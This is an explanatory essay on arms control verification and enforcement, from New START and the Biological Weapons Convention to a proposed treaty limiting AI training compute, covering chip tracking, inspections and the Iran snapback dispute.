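Under New START, in force from 2011, the United States and Russia could each deploy no more than 1,550 nuclear warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, counting each bomber as one warhead. They exchanged full data on these forces every six months, gave each missile and bomber its own identification number, and notified each other when they moved or changed one.

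Each side could then make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage sites and repair plants. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts let them see its front end with covers over the warheads. They could count the warheads without learning much about their design. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

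Ten visits a year can detect cheating even among hundreds of weapons. If Russia had put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles and each visit had checked one missile at random, the chance of detection, by the sampling formula, would have been 40% within a year and 79% within three. A state that added only a few warheads would probably escape detection, but it would gain very little, since each side already had more than a thousand.

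By February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START treaty. They also monitored each other remotely by satellite and signals interception, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty has since expired.

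### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors and no compulsory declarations. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where a veto can block any response. Members later agreed to exchange information each year on matters such as high-security laboratories, but only about half do.

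The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. The United States rejected it, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies at risk.

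Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in December 2022 to strengthen the treaty, including on verification. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban and would develop an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The working group met through 2025 without agreeing on a verification system. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

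Biological weapons programs are hard to inspect partly because no amount of material serves as a threshold, as 8 kg does for plutonium. A state can destroy its stock of a bacterium and grow tonnes more from a vial. Factories also use the same fermenters to make vaccines. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments that want to limit a weapon without giving up the technology's civilian uses.

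### When inspection itself is dangerous

In its 2001 complaint, the United States feared that inspectors would not see enough to catch cheating and would also learn too much about unrelated activities. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between detecting cheating and protecting other information is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

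In their model, one state could build a weapon and another wants to be sure that it has not. The first state chooses how far to open itself to monitoring. If it opens too little, it can cheat with a good chance of success, and the other state will not trust it. If it opens too much, the other state may learn enough about its defences to prefer attacking, or building up its own forces, to keeping the deal. Write t_min for the least openness that makes cheating unattractive and t_max for the most that the inspected state can safely allow. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if

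t_min ≤ t_max.

Suppose inspectors would need a 60% chance of catching a violation to deter it. If the host can safely allow enough access for a 75% chance, the two sides can agree on a level of access in between. If the forbidden work would take place on bases full of other secrets, the host might allow only enough access for a 40% chance, and then no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether a state is complying. With good enough monitoring, a state would see the other's cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it loses nothing by trying one. Mistrust alone therefore does not explain why agreements are rare.

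Between the wars of 1991 and 2003, Iraq kept obstructing weapons inspectors even though it had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. It did so most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the service that guarded him. Inspectors needed to question that service's staff because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. Meanwhile, the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

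Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without any inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on medium-range missiles, but both it and the Soviet Union came to reject them. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987, after American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

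Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how expensive the races were, but not how much of that spending governments would have avoided if inspections had been safe.

New START fits the theory well, since the covers let inspectors count warheads and learn little else. Its collapse also fits, at least on Russia's account. In December 2022 Ukrainian drones struck Engels air base, where Russia keeps some of its nuclear bombers. Two months later President Putin claimed that the West had helped with such attacks and said it was absurd to expect Russia to let American inspectors into the same bases. He may have wanted a pretext, given the much wider dispute, but the theory predicts this kind of fear.

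The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to judge. Its members accepted inspections anywhere, including on military bases, but this seems consistent with the theory because a host is allowed to cover up so much. It is unknown whether inspectors would still see enough to prove a breach, because no such inspection has taken place.

The biological weapons ban shows that states will sometimes sign agreements they cannot verify. Satellites could not verify it and inspectors were not allowed to, so by Coe and Vaynman's argument states should not have agreed to it. One explanation is that Western governments thought germ weapons had little military value and saw no great temptation to cheat. If so, they badly misjudged the Soviet Union.

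Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises a more basic objection, that adversaries must want a deal before the design of inspections matters. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives more weight to politics and argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible. The 1987 missile treaty could support either view, because the new sensor and a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, arrived at about the same time.

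An international inspectorate should ease the problem, because it can report whether a state is complying and keep everything else secret. But states have to trust it to keep those secrets, and Iraq had good reason not to. Coe and Vaynman use the same reasoning to defend the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The agreement provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where visits could have helped an enemy choose targets. Inspectors could request access to other suspicious sites through a dispute procedure that could take 24 days.

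Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until it had assurances about the safety of its facilities and scientists. The main targets, Natanz and Fordow, had been public knowledge for years, and foreign intelligence had found both before Iran declared them, so inspections may have added little to what the attackers knew. Iran still had reason to worry about showing inspectors where it had moved its remaining uranium. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been attacked, but it had yet to restore full inspections.

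## Verifying limits on AI training and research

No treaty yet limits how states train AI models, so plans for inspecting AI projects are still mostly proposals. The most detailed is a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would ban anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until people know how to build such a system safely, which could take decades. The researchers concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist. The draft includes specific numbers and deadlines, so readers can work out where cheating could go undetected.

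The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join later. An Executive Council would govern it, at first with only those two countries as members, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

Inspectors would mostly check chips, because code and ideas are far easier to hide than the thousands of chips behind a frontier model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), focuses on chips for much the same reason.

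### What the draft would ban

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned compute in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

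The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and at a hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed the ban's threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they set the threshold low to leave room for error.

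Any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 compares such a cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university lab.

Suppose each H100 does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Sixteen of them do 8 × 10^15, so they need

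10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds,

or some 14 days, to reach the level at which monitoring begins. Reaching the ban at 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about four years. The draft gives 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes a less precise number format that the chip handles twice as fast. On either estimate, a small unmonitored cluster could do a little training that it should have reported, but it would need years to do what the draft forbids.

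A cheat could get around this by splitting the training among many small clusters. A hundred clusters in different towns, linked over the internet, could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in two weeks. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to find a hundred rooms instead of one building. Slow connections currently make such training inefficient. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this problem will largely disappear. Scher and colleagues would ban research into solving it.

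### Finding the chips that already exist

States would have 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit and move the smaller ones into monitored buildings. The authors expect the authorities to need much longer to find the smallest clusters.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | When authorities should have found it | Time it needs to reach 10^24 FLOP | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 6 hours | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
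| 10,000 | Day 1 | 2 days | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 23 days | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | 8 months | Inspections, monitoring of the black market |
| 16 | Year 2 | 4 years | Monitoring of the black market, with some help from inspections |

Large clusters of AI chips are easy to find because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, along with a substation and power lines that are visible to satellites. Sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. A government might try to hide a big data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, so one proposal is to have inspectors visit every aluminium smelter.

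The timetable is an untested estimate, and the black market is a reason to doubt it. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, but the width of that range shows how uncertain the number is. If the true figure were a million and investigators found 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 could reach the banned level in about two days if someone brought them together. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument against people who would track only new chips because these will soon far outnumber the old ones. They point out that a hidden project needs only enough chips for itself, however small a share of the world's total that is.

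### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Under the draft, monitors would follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until someone certified its destruction.

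Members could normally buy chips from one another but not sell them to outsiders, which would give states a reason to join. Chipmaking machines last longer than chips, so even sales between members would require the consent of both the United States and China. Otherwise a country could join, build factories and leave.

The paper acknowledges that China has its own growing chip industry but still considers monitoring quite feasible. China may not agree to it, however. It is building that industry partly to escape American export controls, and the draft would ask it to admit foreign monitors to the factories and to stop improving the chips.

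### Checking what the chips are doing

The draft allows people to keep running existing models (inference), so inspectors need to know whether a chip is doing that or training a new model. They cannot determine this from the chip's location alone. One method relies on chips exchanging results constantly during training but much less during inference. If inspectors connect the chips with slow cables, the chips can still answer users' questions but cannot easily train a large model together.

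Inspectors can also compare what a site has declared with what its chips could have done, much as the IAEA accounts for the material at a plutonium plant. They estimate total computing from power use, subtract the declared jobs, and rerun some of those jobs to check the declarations. But, as with plutonium, measurement errors matter more at large sites. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so an 8% error in the estimate could hide a run of 10^24 FLOP, which the draft bans. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 0.8% error would be enough. A treaty with a higher threshold would be much easier to verify this way.

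The best-known survey of these methods has a higher threshold in mind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and warn that smaller uses could hide within the sensors' margin of error. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
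- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

They argue that each layer could eventually verify an agreement on its own, and that together the layers would cover one another's weaknesses. They also point out that a cheat will pick the easiest way around the layers. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, a cheat would build a hidden data centre, and inspectors would have a 20% chance of catching him.

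Harack and colleagues focus on how to check a computation without seeing secrets. In their scheme, the two sides jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. A check would go roughly as follows.

1. As a company's chips work, they or a device on the network produce a short string of characters for each piece of data and code. The string reveals nothing about the contents but matches only those contents.
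2. The company gives the strings to the other side.
3. The company later sends the actual data, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the strings and test whether the work followed the rules.
5. Only the result of the test leaves the building.

This would almost let a state prove it had obeyed the rules while keeping its models secret. But it depends on the strings covering all the work, so inspectors would still have to check the hardware for hidden connections and monitor it afterwards.

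A more recent paper by Chinese and Western researchers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), instead groups the methods into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Judging by these names, interviews and site visits belong to the first, the neutral data centre's tests to the second, and chip features and sensors to the third. Shih, Song and colleagues call the three approaches complementary and say that the methods vary in maturity.

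### What works today

| Method | What exists | What testing or use has shown | What is still only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Governments and private analysts already use them | They reveal very large sites but not what the chips are doing | Routine use to check an AI treaty |
| Sales records | Manufacturers and dealers keep them | Smugglers have evaded export controls on a large scale | An international register of chips |
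| Location reports from chips | Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 | Customers choose whether to install it | A compulsory version that owners cannot disable |
| Confidential computing, which shields data inside a chip | Some leading chips have it | Researchers broke it in 2025 with cheap equipment and physical access | A version that can withstand a state that owns the chip |
| Devices that copy network traffic | The basic networking technology is mature | In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the analysis of the traffic as unsolved | Devices that both sides trust, at full scale |
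| Power and other sensors | Ordinary meters | Estimates of computing from power use still need research | Sensors and models accurate enough for a treaty |
| Rerunning declared work | Methods that work on small models | Researchers have found ways to fool early versions | A reliable method for frontier models |
| Neutral data centre | Only designs | None | The whole facility |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Governments have long used both | Nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state | Asylum and an international reporting channel |

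The weakness in confidential computing is serious for a treaty because an inspector has to worry about the machine's owner, who can open it, whereas a bank that rents a cloud server worries mainly about remote hackers. In October 2025, academics showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract the secret keys that several such systems rely on.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers could build verification devices outside the chip within months, whereas new security features inside chips would take years to design and spread. Baker and colleagues also say that cheats could get around the technical layers of verification until there has been substantial progress, but that states could start sooner with whistleblowers and interviews. Harack's team agrees that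 states could set these up quickly but considers them too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves.

MIRI's draft could start earlier because inspectors would stay at the sites and use whatever methods they had. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This rule makes up for the gap in the technology, but by the Oxford estimate, applying it strictly might leave a large part of the world's AI hardware switched off for the first few years.

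Governments could do some of the work on verification before agreeing to any limits. MIRI suggests that the United States and China first exchange information about their most important AI systems, then notify each other of major training runs, and then test verification methods together. The Washington think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare such measures. The two governments would learn more about whether the methods work from a joint test at one ordinary commercial data centre than from another paper, and the test would not commit either side to a ban.

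Monitoring of any kind helps little once a government has expelled the inspectors. Breakout time is how long a party would then need to reach the capability the agreement forbids. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours and 10^26 in 23 days. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend breakout time to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of the AI they already have. Scher and colleagues instead accept the risk of a breakout within weeks and rely on other states to act in that time.

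### Why a fixed threshold gets weaker

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, that is a factor of 3^4, or 81, so a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22. That is barely above the level at which monitoring starts, and 16 unmonitored H100s could train the model in 18 days instead of the four years needed today.

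The factor of three comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. Their uncertainty range works out to about 1.8 to 5.3 a year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that the rate was about four.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after four years to match 10^24 FLOP today | Time on 16 H100s | Years until it drops below 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
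| 1.8 times | 9.5 × 10^22 | 138 days | 7.8 |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days | 4.2 |
| 4 times | 3.9 × 10^21 | 6 days | 3.3 |
| 5.3 times | 1.3 × 10^21 | 2 days | 2.8 |

All four rows assume that small and large training runs improve at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT challenged this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They attributed most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer design, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. By their account, small models have improved far more slowly than the usual figures suggest. If that continues, the draft's thresholds would last longer than four years, because the cheaters they are meant to stop would be training on small clusters. But sudden jumps are hard to predict from an average rate. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by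 a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at once.

The Coalition Technical Body could respond by lowering the thresholds, and in an emergency its head could lower them immediately for up to 30 days. But inspectors would then have to find smaller clusters. If the limit of 16 H100s fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below a single H100 in the third year and cover powerful home computers in the fourth. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

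Training thresholds also miss gains that people get from a finished model, for example by letting it work longer on a problem. The paper said in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research for this to matter much. That assumption now looks less safe. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. If existing models can do much of that research, inspectors will also have to check what people ask them to do, which is much harder than detecting a training run.

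### Limits on research

The draft aims to slow the improvement itself by restricting research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which of this work to allow under supervision and which to ban. A ban would also cover teaching and publishing. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

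To verify these limits, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only some hundreds are essential to frontier work. *Article IX* of an earlier version of the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, drew the auditors from an international agency instead. A French or Indian laboratory might find international auditors easier to accept.

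Whistleblowers would get secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation, and other members would offer them and their families asylum. Contracts that forbade such reports would be void. Whistleblowers could also be paid, but governments may see this as bribing citizens to betray their country.

Whistleblowers are a bigger threat to large projects than to small ones. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. The real numbers will depend on how loyal and how frightened the staff are, and a state can choose staff for both. But new ideas often come from small groups, and the paper admits that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different kind of AI without anyone noticing. This is probably the weakest part of the scheme.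 Biological weapons pose a similar problem, because inspectors have no minimum quantity of material to look for there either.

### Who can order an inspection

The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites outside the declared system. Any member could request one if it had credible information about a violation. The accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, including private cars, which chemical weapons inspectors may not search. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year, and both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors.

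Operators could not hide a large data centre in a day. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so removing 10,000 chips would mean moving more than 160 tonnes, and the cooling and power systems would still be there. But erasing the records of what the chips had been doing would take much less than a day. Inspectors could therefore probably prove that an undeclared cluster existed, which is itself a violation, but not necessarily what it had trained.

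Twenty visits are too few to find a hidden data centre by random search. If a country had 500 buildings with enough power for one, and one of them contained it, inspectors who visited 20 at random would have a 4% chance of finding it. They would need intelligence agencies to tell them which buildings to visit.

The Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, approves inspections by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself or of a friendly country, while a smaller country would have no vote on inspections of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, no accused country has a vote on whether it is inspected.

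The earlier version had no such veto. Article III set up a council of 15, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and Article X let a majority approve an inspection. Neither China nor the United States could have stopped an inspection that eight other members supported. Scher and colleagues say that their newer arrangement reflects the actual distribution of power and limits the parties' autonomy as little as possible. They may well be right that both countries would refuse to let eight other governments order inspections of their military sites. But the agreement most needs inspections in these two countries, because they have most of the frontier developers and the most reason to suspect each other, and the veto lets either one block an inspection.

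The rest of the draft partly offsets this. The United States and China would each keep their own intelligence effort, and refusing an inspection would itself look suspicious. Each would also have some leverage, because its inspectors must approve every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could stop approving Chinese runs. China could do the same to American runs, and a dispute over one building might halt all legal training above 10^22 FLOP in both countries. A state that could not get a satisfactory answer would have to turn to the draft's dispute procedure, "protective actions" or exit clause.

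### Secrets, surveillance and the freedom to do research

As with weapons inspections, governments and companies may fear that verification would expose their secrets. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes US-China talks on AI safety as vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security. Scher and colleagues reply that sensitive sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring, and that inspectors could not take data away from a training site. They would also keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible. Harack and colleagues advise governments to start building AI data centres away from military equipment now, before any treaty exists.

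However, the draft undermines this reply by requiring the Technical Body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Japanese company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would have to show the Technical Body all its code and data, and could reasonably worry that some of it would reach its American and Chinese competitors. The Oxford design would protect such secrets much better, but nobody has built it yet.

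Critics may also fear that governments would use the tracking of chips and researchers to control their own citizens. The authors accept that the draft could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first controls a superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten people, might gain unchallengeable power. They also propose narrow legal powers and international control over their use. This reply will persuade people who think superintelligence is close, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting real surveillance now to prevent a distant danger. Baker and colleagues propose a milder scheme that would monitor only very large computing projects and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors, though these would make interviews more useful.

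Scher and colleagues say that restricting the freedom to do research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative here, because a limit on chips fails if algorithms keep improving. As precedents they cite the secrecy that American law imposes on nuclear weapons research, and the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with DNA. Neither precedent goes as far as the draft. The biologists accepted their limits voluntarily. The nuclear rules apply even to ideas that private citizens work out for themselves, but American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and dropped the case after others published similar information.

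## Finding a breach and responding together

An inspector who finds uranium traces in the wrong building, or a room full of undeclared AI chips, can do little except report it. Someone then has to decide whether the facts amount to a breach and, if they do, someone has to penalize the offender. Agreements usually give these three steps to different bodies, so a state that cannot stop inspectors from establishing the facts may still be able to block the ruling or the penalty.

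### Who rules, who punishes and who can block

| | IAEA | Chemical Weapons Convention | WTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes the facts | Inspectors, who report through the Director General | The convention's inspectors and investigators | A panel, usually of three people |
| Rules on a breach | Board of Governors, by majority | The members' council or full conference, by two-thirds if they cannot agree | The same panel, then the Appellate Body if a party appeals |
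| Imposes a cost | Security Council | The conference can suspend a member's rights; only the Security Council can order sanctions | The winner, up to a limit that arbitrators set |
| Where one state can stop it | At the penalty, by a permanent member's veto | At the penalty, by the same veto | At the ruling, by an appeal that nobody can hear |

The IAEA's board has 35 members and can find a breach by a simple majority of those voting, so an accused state and a few allies cannot block the finding. But the agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical help, ask for its equipment back and suspend a member's privileges. Heavier sanctions have to come from the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto them even when it is the accused. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes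 on sanctions or force.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the veto for two of the three steps. In 2015 the Security Council set up a team to find out who was using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the next month Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The convention's members then voted, 82 to 24, to let their own organisation's investigators name the culprits. These investigators blamed the Syrian air force in 2020, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. The suspension did very little harm to Bashar al-Assad's government, and the Security Council never imposed sanctions on it for the attacks.

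The WTO has no veto of this kind, at least on paper. Its members adopt a panel's ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Before 1995, the loser could block a ruling by objecting. If the loser does not comply with an adopted ruling, the winner may raise tariffs against it in proportion to the harm.

This worked well against the steel tariffs that President George W. Bush imposed in March 2002. WTO judges ruled against them in November 2003, the EU prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush withdrew his tariffs the following month. It worked badly for Antigua and Barbuda, which won a case against American limits on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed the islands to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, but the United States kept the limits. WTO members reach the verdict together, but the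 injured state has to retaliate itself, and a small state with a good case may lack the means to do so.

The United States disabled the system by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, which should have seven judges and needs three to hear a case. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and refused to approve new ones, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020. WTO members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing party can now halt a case indefinitely by appealing to a body that cannot hear it, as the United States did over its tariffs on Chinese goods. China, the EU, Japan and several dozen other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

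### How likely a response has to be

A simple model shows how much the later steps matter. Let G be what a state gains from cheating if nobody punishes it, and P what it loses if somebody does. Inspectors detect cheating with probability q, and others respond to a detected breach with probability r. The cheat is then punished with probability qr, and its expected payoff is

(1 − qr)G − qrP.

This is negative, and cheating fails to pay, when

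qr > G/(G + P).

Suppose G = 10 and P = 30, so the threshold is 10/40, or 0.25, and suppose inspectors catch 80% of cheats. If other states respond to a fifth of the cases they learn about, qr is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the cheat can expect to gain 3.6. If they respond to half, qr is 0.4, and the cheat can expect to lose 6.

Better inspections would not help in the first case, because even if inspectors caught every violation, qr would rise only to 0.2, still below the threshold. A government that spends its whole budget on sensors and satellites may collect excellent evidence of violations that nobody punishes.

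Responding to a breach takes two steps, a ruling and a penalty. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of cheats, the responsible body rules against 60% of those caught, and a penalty follows half of those rulings. A cheat then has a 24% chance of being penalized (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24), which makes cheating just about worthwhile, even though none of the three rates looks alarming alone.

A heavier penalty could make up for a low chance of being punished. With r at 0.2 and q at 0.8, P would have to rise from 30 to more than 52.5. But countries that impose sanctions lose trade and sometimes allies, so governments may be less willing to use a harsher penalty. The model also uses the same r for every country, but in the Security Council r is close to zero for the permanent members and low for their friends.

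Cheating would also be harder to deter under an agreement on AI because G could be much larger. A government that thinks superintelligence would put it permanently ahead might value cheating at 90 instead of 10. The threshold would then be 0.75, and with q still at 0.8, other states would have to respond to about 94% of detected breaches. If the advantage were permanent, they would also have to respond before the cheating government obtained it, because afterwards they might not be able to impose the penalty.

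### Turning the veto around

Diplomats working on Iran's nuclear programme tried to raise r by changing what the Security Council would vote on. The Council had imposed sanctions from 2006, after the IAEA's board reported Iran for failing to cooperate with an investigation. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection. The Council then lifted the sanctions in resolution 2231. Western governments feared that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions.

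The resolution therefore included a snapback, a clause for automatically restoring lifted sanctions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, the process begins when a participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue the relief.

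Normally Russia can protect Iran by vetoing a resolution that imposes sanctions. Under snapback, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and Britain or France could veto that resolution. Russia and China voted for this arrangement in 2015.

Snapback also let a participant act on its own belief that Iran had broken the deal, without a ruling from a court or board. This made the clause quick to use and hard to obstruct, but it left nobody to decide whether a participant was using it properly.

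President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began exceeding those limits a year later. The deterrence formula assumes that a state loses nothing by complying. A state that expects the penalty whether or not it complies has no reason to avoid a breach.

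In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback itself, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's other fourteen members, including Britain and France, rejected this argument, and no UN sanctions returned.

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites that Iran had failed to explain during years of investigation. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the attacks. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback. They offered to delay it by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United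 States, but found its response unsatisfactory.

On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief got four votes in the Council. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four. Each needed nine, so both failed without a veto. According to Western governments, the sanctions returned on 27 September. They include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on certain assets.

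### Why Russia and China say nothing happened

Russia and China deny that the sanctions came back. According to the United Nations record of a Council debate in March 2026, the Russian envoy argued that the United States gave up its right to use the snapback by leaving the deal, and that the three European countries lost theirs through "chronic violations" of it. The Europeans had kept some of their sanctions on Iran past October 2023, when the deal said they should end. Russia and China also say that the Europeans skipped steps in the deal's procedure for settling disputes.

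A second argument is that Resolution 2231 has expired. It was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal formally took effect. At a Council meeting in September 2026, China's envoy said that this had ended the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. Iran repeated the point in a letter of 2 December, saying that the Secretary-General no longer had any mandate even to report on the resolution (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*).

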